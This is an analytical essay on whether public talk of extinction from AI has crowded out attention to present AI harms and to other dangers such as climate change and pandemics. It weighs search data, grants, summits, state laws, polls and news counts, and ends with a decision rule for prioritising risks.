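The main policy, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, came after months of talk about extinction but also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job loss. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". During those months, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and other immediate concerns. These bills are weaker evidence than the order, because introducing a bill takes far less of a legislature's time than passing one.

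For web searches, Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model. General interest in AI raises both interest in existential risk and interest in, say, algorithmic bias, so the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. The model tries to remove this common cause:

interest in a topic = a × interest in existential risk + b × interest in AI + other causes

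The coefficient *a* is the effect of interest. A value of −0.3 means that when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, interest in the topic falls by 0.3 standard deviations. The model gives the true effect only if the "other causes" of interest in the topic are unrelated to the other causes of interest in existential risk. Grunewald estimated *a* for 14 topics, people and organisations, including these:

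| Search topic | Estimated effect (*a*) | 95% confidence interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender (a critic of AI hype) | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

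The last column, also in standard deviations, compares the months after the surge of interest in existential risk with the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge.

Ten of the 14 estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Of the other four, two were positive and two negative. We would expect fewer than one such result by chance, so some of these links may be real. Searches for copyright rose a lot even though the estimate for them was negative. Partial crowding out would look like this in a growing field, with the topic gaining less than it otherwise would have. Copyright is a poor test, though, because most searches for it have nothing to do with AI.

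Grunewald admitted that the model was surely wrong, since it left out other things that could affect both kinds of search. One check also suggests that the model could easily miss a real effect. Interest in existential risk should strongly increase searches for the people best known for warning about it. But the estimated effect was only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down, and −0.1 for Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. If the model could barely detect those links, its near-zero estimate for algorithmic bias is weak evidence that there was no effect.

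The critics' gains can also be read in two ways. Bender, Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of AI hype, each suddenly gained Twitter followers around the time existential risk was in the news or soon after. Reporters writing about the extinction statement needed someone to disagree with it, and the critics were an obvious choice. They may have become better known for their views on extinction without drawing much more attention to biased software.

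Grants are closer to what Calo and Buolamwini worried about. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. On November 1, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million to work on AI's current harms. These figures make an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, and Grunewald's table covered only two funders, both already committed to this kind of work. Those two funders might have given more because they thought existential risk was getting too much attention. The figures don't cover government research budgets or companies' own ethics teams.

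The comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and concern about climate change could in principle have distracted people from it. One specialist thought this had not happened, because rich countries turned to climate change only after making progress on air pollution, and poor countries never forgot about it.

Grunewald concluded that there was "some reason to think" that attention to existential risk had not so far reduced attention or resources for current harms. That seems right for 2023, provided it is read as a weak claim. Grunewald also came to think that this question mattered less than the size of the risks, since nobody would object to attention moving from a small danger to a large one.

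*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some support for that last point. It uses language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values. Better evidence about the size of the risk could therefore settle part of the dispute, but people who agree on its size can still disagree about whether a legislature's time would do more good elsewhere.

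### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to put the charge into a form that philosophers could assess. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
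- It lets companies frame the debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

They found little support for any of these effects. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that, and may also explain the growth in talk of extinction. Executives in many industries have long influenced policy, and they usually play down risks, as tobacco companies did. Frightening legislators would be a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. On the fourth effect, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk the same year.

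As for the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention isn't always zero-sum and that focusing on existential risk may even draw attention to other risks. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this does nothing to reduce the danger that matters.

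The analysis by Swoboda and colleagues is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear of extinction for their own benefit, but a weaker answer to Calo's argument, which rests mainly on money and attention being finite. That premise is not one of the four effects, so all four could be false and a ministry could still move its only AI specialists from bias to bioweapons. Swoboda and colleagues also take much of their evidence that current harms did not lose attention from Grunewald, so the two should not count as independent findings. One member of Swoboda's group works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

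The other side has not measured institutional crowding out either. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the speculative risks that dominated the UK's AI safety summit and the G7's discussions of AI. They reviewed 167 papers, mostly academic, and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. The review is a useful account of the documented harms, but they would also have needed to measure officials' attention to show that the gap exists, for example by counting how much time officials spent on each kind of risk. Showing that talk of extinction caused the gap would also require knowing what officials would otherwise have discussed.

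A convincing test would compare the staff, budgets or hearing time devoted to bias, fraud and similar harms before and after spring 2023, preferably across places where officials heard different amounts of talk about extinction. Nobody seems to have done this, so the best available evidence is what governments did afterward.

### Bias and the UK institute

The critics' strongest example comes from Britain. The government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of its safety summit, to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's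 *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The institute began with both kinds of risk, then dropped bias but kept the extreme risks and some immediate harms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), listed its concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Dropping bias looks like crowding out, but the change separated security from social justice more than it separated future risks from present ones.

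It is also unclear how much work on bias the institute had to give up. Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement mostly made an earlier choice official. Any crowding out would then date back to 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, which would make the critics' explanation more plausible.

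Politics and economics are the likelier causes of the 2025 decision. Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Earlier that week, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that governments were too averse to risk. The institute dropped "safety" from its name at the same time as it dropped bias from its remit, which we would not expect if supporters of the safety agenda had been winning. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, ending both its measures against bias and its reporting rules for the most powerful models.

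Similarly, in Canada, a member of the government's AI strategy task force wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the 30 members focused on safety, while everyone else was there to talk about growth. If anything crowded out these governments' work on bias, it was more likely the desire for investment than fear of extinction. That desire seems to have crowded out some of the work on extinction risk as well.

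### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The critics were mostly right about the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Of its four round tables on risk, three covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or job loss, but thought that national governments and existing international bodies could deal with them better. This division of labour is reasonable if those governments and bodies do deal with them.

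The summit also gave others a reason to talk about present harms. On its first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris said in a speech in London that existential threats were "profound" but that there were "additional threats that also demand our action". *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the speech as an implicit counterpoint to the summit's agenda. A speech about AI systems that falsely accuse people or deny them benefits would probably have attracted fewer reporters without a summit about extinction. The round tables suggest crowding out and the speech suggests the opposite, and we can't tell from one week which effect was larger.

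Extreme risks soon lost their place at the top of the summit agenda. The Seoul summit in May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety. The Paris summit in February 2025, 15 months after Bletchley, dropped "safety" from the title. It was called the "AI Action Summit", and its themes included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. New Delhi held an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. The later agendas gave more room to social questions but also to investment, so people working on bias did not simply gain from the end of the focus on extinction.

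### Laws in the American states

Since Congress has passed little on AI, the states offer the best record of what legislators do when both agendas are in front of them. They introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, on matters from simple disclosure to safety testing and bans on new data centres. The three states with the best-known laws on frontier models (the most powerful AI systems) have all passed laws on more immediate harms as well:

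| State | Law on frontier models | Example of a law on immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53: published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | SB 243: rules for companion chatbots, including on users' suicidal thoughts |
| New York | RAISE Act: published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | A 2025 law with similar rules for companion chatbots |
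| Illinois | SB 315: annual independent audits from 2028 | HB 3773: a ban on discriminatory uses of AI in hiring and other employment decisions |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) give the details of the frontier laws. Newsom signed the two California laws two weeks apart in 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill on catastrophic risk. If legislators had time for only one kind of AI law, we would expect states that passed one kind to neglect the other, but California, New York and Illinois did not.

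This is evidence against a crowding-out rate near 1, but not against a smaller one. California and New York have large legislatures that pass many laws of every kind, and public alarm about AI was growing anyway. Without SB 53, Californian legislators might have passed a stronger law on chatbots or hiring. The laws also differ in how much they demand. Requiring a few rich companies to publish documents may be easier than making every employer test its hiring software, which is roughly what Calo predicted.

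In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in hiring, lending and other important decisions. In 2025 it postponed the law before it had taken effect, mainly because businesses that would have had to comply opposed it. A law against AI bias can evidently stall for reasons other than concern about extinction.

Some rules could also address both AI's current problems and its catastrophic risks. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. But whistleblower protection, for example, does both only if it covers reports of discriminatory models as well as dangerous ones, and SB 53 is mostly about catastrophic risk.

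### The 2026 midterms

By the midterm elections in November 2026, immediate concerns dominated the politics of AI. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. This suggests that the extinction statement, published three and a half years earlier, did not cause a lasting distraction from such concerns, although talk of extinction may have helped make AI a political subject in the first place.

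People worried about catastrophe did well too. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, were two of the first candidates to stand on AI. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that they announced their campaigns for the House of Representatives in the same week, and that the children's charity Common Sense Media was promoting a Californian ballot measure on AI and child safety. After the election, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well and the industry's groups badly. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are only weak evidence of what voters wanted.

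The two agendas therefore seem to have grown together in American politics, at least since 2025. They had a common opponent. In March 2026 the White House published a policy framework that focused on overriding state AI laws, which would threaten rules on both frontier models and chatbots. People who disagree about the risk of extinction had good reason to cooperate against it, but they may stop cooperating once the threat has passed.

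A possible deal in Congress could still set advocates of frontier safety against people with other concerns about AI. Some people have suggested that frontier safety advocates should accept a federal law overriding state laws, presumably in return for national rules on the most powerful models. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against this, partly because it would confirm the suspicion that people worried about AI safety are "in bed with industry". It also predicts the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, with other concerns about AI crowding out frontier safety in the coming years and leaving its advocates in need of allies. But if they took the deal, and states lost their laws on hiring and chatbots in exchange for a federal law on catastrophe, the critics of 2023 would have a clear example of the trade-off they warned about.

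## AI against climate change, war and pandemics in public concern

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote that treating extinction from AI as a global priority "seems likely to distract our attention" from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Three of the four research AI at universities in Montreal, and the other works at Google.

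### Why extinction might win the competition

Those who argue that attention to one danger crowds out concern about others point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can't study every danger at once, and money spent on one problem is not available for another. They add that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so public attention gathers on a few subjects. A statement by famous scientists could therefore shift attention much further than it would on its own, as reporters cover it and officials respond to the reporters.

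Richards and colleagues also think extinction has an unfair advantage when dangers are ranked. Someone who multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, and counts extinction as infinitely bad, will rank it first however unlikely it is. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Few people reason this way about asteroids. A large one could wipe out humanity, but societies spend little on deflecting them because the money would come from more pressing problems. Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they don't want research on it to stop.

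If they are right, attention to climate change should have started to fall after attention to AI extinction rose, and should have fallen most where people heard most about AI extinction. A new subject that simply takes up space would draw a little attention from every older one, but if editors and politicians copy one another, some older subjects could lose far more than their share.

Most of the available figures cover AI in general, including new products and share prices, so the test is biased in favor of the argument that attention to AI risk crowds out other concerns. If all AI news together displaced little climate news, news about extinction from AI displaced even less.

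### Where AI ranks among dangers

AI can rank as a leading fear or a negligible one, depending on the question. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and found that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powers. Many people described AI "taking control", so the poll captured the fear discussed in the Noema essay as well as fears about jobs. But asking about the next five years probably raised the share who named AI, just as asking about the future raised the share who named the environment in the experiment by Yeager and colleagues.

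People named AI much less often when they had to think of dangers themselves than when they chose from a list. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities, a think tank, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A year earlier, YouGov had asked people to pick up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Unprompted, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
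|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI scored nearly twice as high in the YouGov poll, which listed it as an option, even though most people there seem to have picked only two causes, while most people in the other poll named three. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible but not think of it unprompted, or may think of it and worry about looking silly. Either way, the 9% is a better measure of what comes to mind than of what people fear.

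Limiting people to three answers also creates trade-offs between them. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. Rethink Priorities thought this might be because few of them named climate change, which left room for another answer. To allow for the limit, the researchers compared the real answers with 1,000 shuffled versions, and reported no notable link between naming AI and naming climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. But only about 130 people named AI, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest link.

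Few Americans name AI or climate change as the country's most important problem. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures up to September 2026, 26% named the government, 17% the cost of living and 4% the war in the Middle East. The environment and advances in technology got 1% each. Even if everyone who named technology would otherwise have named the environment, the environment would have reached only 2%.

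Other polls taken before the midterms had similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as the top issues, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported another survey that had the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026) covered 107 countries and found that the economy, work, governance and safety were the top concerns worldwide. If something is pushing climate change down people's lists of priorities, prices and wars are much more likely causes than AI.

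Concern looks different when people rate each problem separately. In April 2026, 39% of Americans called climate change a very big problem, according to Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), though hardly any would have called it the most important one. Worries about AI and other dangers also tend to go together. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) describes research by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, who found that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime rate climate change, pandemics and AI as more severe than others do, and are more willing to make sacrifices to prevent them. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who fear one form of apocalypse have little fear left for the rest, though it doesn't show that fear of one causes fear of another.

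### Which came first

The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Use of the term "AI" in online newspapers and magazines also surged in late 2022 and throughout 2023, according to an analysis summarised by MarketingProfs. So if AI displaced climate change in public concern, we would expect concern about climate change to start falling in 2023.

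Worldwide newspaper coverage of climate change peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025). It was still the third highest on record in 2023, when AI news was surging. It then fell to seventh in 2024 and tenth in 2025, when it was 38% below the peak, so AI may have had a delayed effect.

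The peak was also unusual. The pandemic had delayed the UN climate conference in Glasgow from 2020, and *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* (reportearth, 2025) suggests that the conference released a year of pent-up journalism. Some decline was likely afterwards whatever else happened.

By mid-2025 climate coverage had fallen in Europe, North America and Oceania, but not in Africa, Asia or Latin America. In Britain it had fallen to about its level during the pandemic. James Painter, who studies climate coverage at Oxford, blamed a lack of newsworthy events and a government that was avoiding a "toxic" subject. He also noted that many British articles now discuss "net zero" without using the words that the Observatory counts, so the true fall is probably smaller. Rogelio Fernández Reyes, of the Observatory, thought the turning point in Europe came in early 2022, before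 ChatGPT was released, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made energy security a higher priority.

The United States has the most complete figures. The news counts here come from Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). The figures for serious national issues come from Research!America (2026), which lets people choose three issues.

| Measure | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
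|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 37%, 38% | 52%, 51% | 50%, 52% |
| Chose climate change as one of three most serious issues | 26.5% (2022) | 28.1%, 26.4% | 14.5% (2026) |
| Online news stories mentioning climate change | 2.4% (2021) | About 2.1% (2022 to November 2024) | 1.2% (December 2024 to March 2026) |

While worry about AI rose by 14 points, the share choosing climate change barely moved, and news coverage of climate change fell only slightly. Both dropped sharply after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Part of the drop in the survey is probably due to a change in the answer options, since "political conflict" went from 27.2% in 2024 to 0.0% in 2026. But that change can't explain why news coverage fell at about the same time.

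Americans did not become less worried about climate change as coverage of it fell. Their worry was near a record high in 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026). The same poll found that 44% thought the news underestimated the problem, up from 38% a year earlier. Among Republicans, however, worry fell to a new low of 6%. This party divide suggests that politics, rather than attention to AI, explains the drop, since Republicans and Democrats hear about the same AI models.

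In the Research!America survey, the share choosing COVID-19 fell from 52.1% in 2022 to 20.4% in 2023. The obvious explanation is that far fewer people were dying of COVID-19, but because AI took off at the same time, the drop could easily be mistaken for evidence that AI had displaced concern about pandemics.

### How much news AI could have displaced

The timing helps AI's defenders less after 2024, because AI coverage rose sharply again in 2025, just as American climate coverage fell sharply. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, counted stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that about 10% mentioned AI and about 2% mentioned climate change.

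These figures allow a rough estimate of how much climate coverage AI could have displaced. If AI had gone from no coverage to 10% of stories and taken space from every other subject in proportion, climate change would have lost a tenth of its share. In the United States, it would have fallen from 2.2% of stories to about 2.0%. It actually fell to 1.2%, so AI would explain about a fifth of the drop. This estimate overstates AI's effect in one respect, because AI was already in the news before 2025. But AI may also compete more directly with climate change than with football or crime, since stories about AI and climate change often need the same science and business reporters.

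War also competes with climate change for news coverage. In March 2026, stories about the war with Iran made up 10.5% of American news coverage, as much as AI did in Simon's count. Worldwide climate coverage was 33% lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *The electrostates of the future v the petrostates of the past* (2026), though AI and politics could have contributed to the fall as well as the war. In a comment on the reportearth article, Fernández Reyes attributed an earlier fall in climate coverage in the Middle East to the war in Gaza, which had dominated the news there. But the war with Iran can't explain the whole decline in American climate coverage, because climate's share of the news reached its lowest point in January, the month before the fighting began.

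Politics explains more of the drop in climate coverage than competition from AI does. UN climate conferences usually produce a spike in coverage, but the Trump administration sent nobody to the one in Brazil in November 2025, and the five leading American newspapers ran 362 articles mentioning climate change that month, fewer than in any other month of the year except May. Some newsrooms have also cut climate reporters.

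Climate coverage can still recover when the climate makes news. In August 2026, during severe heat and drought, newspapers in the European Union ran 33% more climate coverage than a year before, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026). This was an exception, since worldwide coverage for the first eight months of the year was 25% lower than in 2025. But it happened while AI was still booming, which shows that AI had not permanently displaced climate coverage.

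Richards and colleagues may have been right that people would copy each other but wrong about what would trigger it. The climate opinion researcher Anthony Leiserowitz describes a "spiral of climate silence", in which people hear less about climate change in the news and so talk about it less themselves. He says other issues, such as the Iran war, have "leapfrogged" climate change, but there is no evidence that people care less about it (Media and Climate Change Observatory, *It reads like satire*, 2026). I think these figures point to American politics as the main cause of the recent US decline, with war and prices mattering more in Europe and AI contributing modestly since 2025.

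### Money and careers

Funding and working hours are harder to increase than public concern, so AI is more likely to have drawn them away from other dangers. The clearest case is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on AI. It had also promoted work on pandemics and nuclear war, and it kept its older advice on those subjects, but most of its new effort would go to AI. An adviser who spends an hour with a future AI researcher can't spend it with a future biologist, so unless the organisation grows, its crowding-out rate is close to 1.

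80,000 Hours made this choice deliberately, however. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and had come to think that extremely capable AI might arrive within a few years. Whether people see a sensible change of priorities or the distraction that Richards and colleagues predicted will depend on whether they agree with that forecast, but pandemic prevention loses potential recruits either way.

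Some of the largest losses of philanthropic funding for other dangers had nothing to do with AI. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear weapons, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. The Future Fund, which supported work on both AI and pandemics, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out. In a comparison of pandemic grants before and after ChatGPT's release, the effect of FTX's bankruptcy would therefore look like an effect of AI.

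Climate philanthropy is too large for AI safety to have taken much from it. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that giving to limit climate change grew by about 20% in 2023, to at least $9 billion. Philanthropists were then spending roughly $100 million a year on AI safety. Even if all of that had been diverted from climate work, it would have reduced climate giving by only about 1%. Private funding for nuclear risk was only tens of millions of dollars a year, and a few of the same donors support work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The small fields that share donors and recruits with AI safety could therefore lose much more, relative to their size, than climate work could.

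### Dangers that AI makes worse

Concern about AI can also bring attention and rules to older dangers that AI might make worse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told agencies that fund biological research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Biosecurity specialists had wanted such screening for years, and fear that AI could help someone build a biological weapon gave officials a new reason to act. Concern about AI thus helped efforts to prevent pandemics while the order was in force, though President Trump later revoked it. The British AI Security Institute likewise studies biological weapons and cyber-attacks because AI might make both easier.

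Energy use connects AI to climate change. Americans became more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). In a separate poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Some may have been thinking of noise or electricity bills rather than the climate, but campaigning against a data centre can still draw people into arguments about where electricity should come from.

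News stories rarely connect AI to climate change explicitly. Simon found that only about 0.05% of stories mentioned both. If the two subjects were unrelated, we would expect 10% of the 2% of stories about climate change to mention AI as well. That would be 0.2% of all stories, four times as many as Simon found. The count may miss some overlap, because a reporter can write about a data centre's gas turbines and the neighbours' electricity bills without using the words "climate change".

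## How limited attention should affect which risks come first

People deciding which danger to publicise, fund or regulate rarely know how much attention it will take from other dangers. They can often decide anyway, because they only need to know whether the loss would outweigh the gain.

### A rule for drawing attention to a danger

Suppose a campaign would draw attention to danger A, partly at the expense of danger B. The campaign is worthwhile if:

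value of a unit of attention to A > crowding-out rate × value of a unit taken from B

The value of an extra unit of attention to a danger is the good it would do, for example by prompting a law or a grant, not how bad the danger is.

Suppose A gains 10 units of attention, a unit of attention to B is worth twice as much as a unit of attention to A, and the rate is 0.3. B loses 3 units, which are worth as much as 6 units of attention to A. The campaign gains 10 and loses 6, so it does more good than harm even though attention to B is more valuable. The break-even rate is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.

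| Where A's 10 units come from | Change in attention to B | Value gained from A | Value gained or lost from B | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly from B (rate 0.3) | −3 | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Partly from B (rate 0.5) | −5 | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Entirely from B (rate 1) | −10 | +10 | −20 | −10 |
| Sport and entertainment (rate 0) | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Sport and entertainment, while A also raises B (rate −0.2) | +2 | +10 | +4 | +14 |

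The last two rows give no value to attention lost from sport and entertainment, which many people would dispute. When several dangers lose attention, each loss has to be multiplied by the value of attention to that danger.

Swiss news outlets published about one fewer climate article for every 11 articles about COVID-19. At that rate, the lost climate coverage alone would have made the extra pandemic coverage a mistake only if a climate article was worth more than about 11 times as much as a COVID-19 article.

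If the rate is between 0 and 1, someone who thinks attention to A is worth at least as much as attention to B should draw attention to A, and someone who thinks attention to A is worthless should not. The exact rate matters only to people who think attention to A is worth something, but less than attention to B. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, seem to be in this position. They write that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks from AI seriously, but they want the debate to concentrate on accountability.

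The right crowding-out rate to use also depends on whose attention is at stake. For readers of news about AI, the best estimates are around zero. When a fixed budget is split between two dangers, the rate is 1 because each dollar spent on one is taken from the other, so the next dollar should go wherever it does more good.

### Why present attention is a poor guide to value

News coverage does not show where more attention would do the most good. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often three large news outlets mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of it, although terrorism killed 16 people that year.

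This doesn't prove that newspapers should run more stories about heart disease, since another story might not save anyone. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* divides the value of extra effort into three parts:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Solvability, or tractability, is how much of the problem people would solve by doubling the effort.
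- Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem.

Multiplied together, they give the good done by each extra dollar:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose that solving a problem is worth 1,000 units of good and that doubling the effort would solve 10% of it. If people already spend $10 million on it, another $1 million is a 10% increase, which would solve about 1% of the problem and do 10 units of good. If they already spend $1 billion, the same $1 million would do only 0.1 units of good.

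The difference comes from diminishing returns, which 80,000 Hours attributes to people taking the easiest opportunities first. It thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort achieves about the same amount. If this also holds for news coverage, we can apply it to Simon's count, in which about 10% of stories mentioned AI and 2% mentioned climate change. If the two dangers were equally large and equally solvable, an extra climate story would do five times as much good as an extra AI story, and the break-even rate for more AI coverage would be 0.2. But extinction from AI gets much less coverage than AI as a whole, so an extra story about extinction could do more good than an extra climate story.

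Attention doesn't always have diminishing returns, though. A bill that needs 51 votes fails if only 50 legislators care enough to vote for it, and most of the benefit of eradicating a disease comes from eliminating the last few cases.

People may also have good reasons for neglecting a problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Few research institutes work on preventing it, partly because many scientists think this is very hard to do.

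Good and bad reasons for giving a risk low priority can be hard to separate. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries. Every strategy strongly emphasised development, while six gave safety little prominence. This might be sensible for governments that are short of clinics and electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think that is only part of the explanation, because disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job loss are already happening, and because large technology firms influence governments' priorities.

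They also argue that no country can address the concentration of AI power alone. A minister in a country that builds no advanced AI might therefore achieve more with an hour spent on election disinformation than with an hour spent on concentration of power. So two governments could agree on the size of every risk and still be right to put different ones first.

Estimates of scale depend on values too. In its framework, 80,000 Hours treats a one percentage point cut in extinction risk as equal in scale to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. It calls such comparisons extremely uncertain, and someone who gives less weight to future generations would reach a different figure. The way people define a problem also affects its score. Malaria, for instance, looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health to work on.

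### When experts rank the risks

Surveying experts avoids some of the biases of the news, but it doesn't produce a clear order. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The five risks rated most severe scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. They included both dangerous AI capabilities and false information, which suggests that neither future catastrophes nor present harms should come first as a group.

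The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if organisations and governments carried on as usual and about 12% if they took cost-effective precautions. The drop might mean the risk is relatively solvable, but Saeri and colleagues note that a high estimate has more room to fall.

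Even a reliable ranking would not always justify dealing with the worst danger first. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes, each of which will halve future consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, now and later. While society faces both, it would pay 40% to avert one. Once it has averted one, people in the future will be richer and the other catastrophe will hurt them less, so society would pay only 33% to avert it. The best choice is therefore to avert only one, although each looked worth averting on its own. In another of the paper's examples, with three catastrophes, it is best to avert the two lesser ones and leave the worst.

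These results apply to projects large enough to change the whole economy, not to campaigns, audits or research grants. But the example also shows that a second danger can be a reason to care more about the first. Society would pay 40% to avert a catastrophe when another is coming and only 33% when it is the only one. If one of the dangers would kill everyone, the opposite could be true, because averting a recession matters less if everyone will die before it happens.

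### How much a small chance should count

After looking for evidence of distraction, Grunewald came to see the argument about it as secondary to the real disagreement, which is about the size of the risk. For example, if the risk of extinction from AI is minuscule, it has no place in policy debates. The decision rule partly supports this view, since the exact rate matters only to people who place some value on attention to extinction, but less than on attention to present harms.

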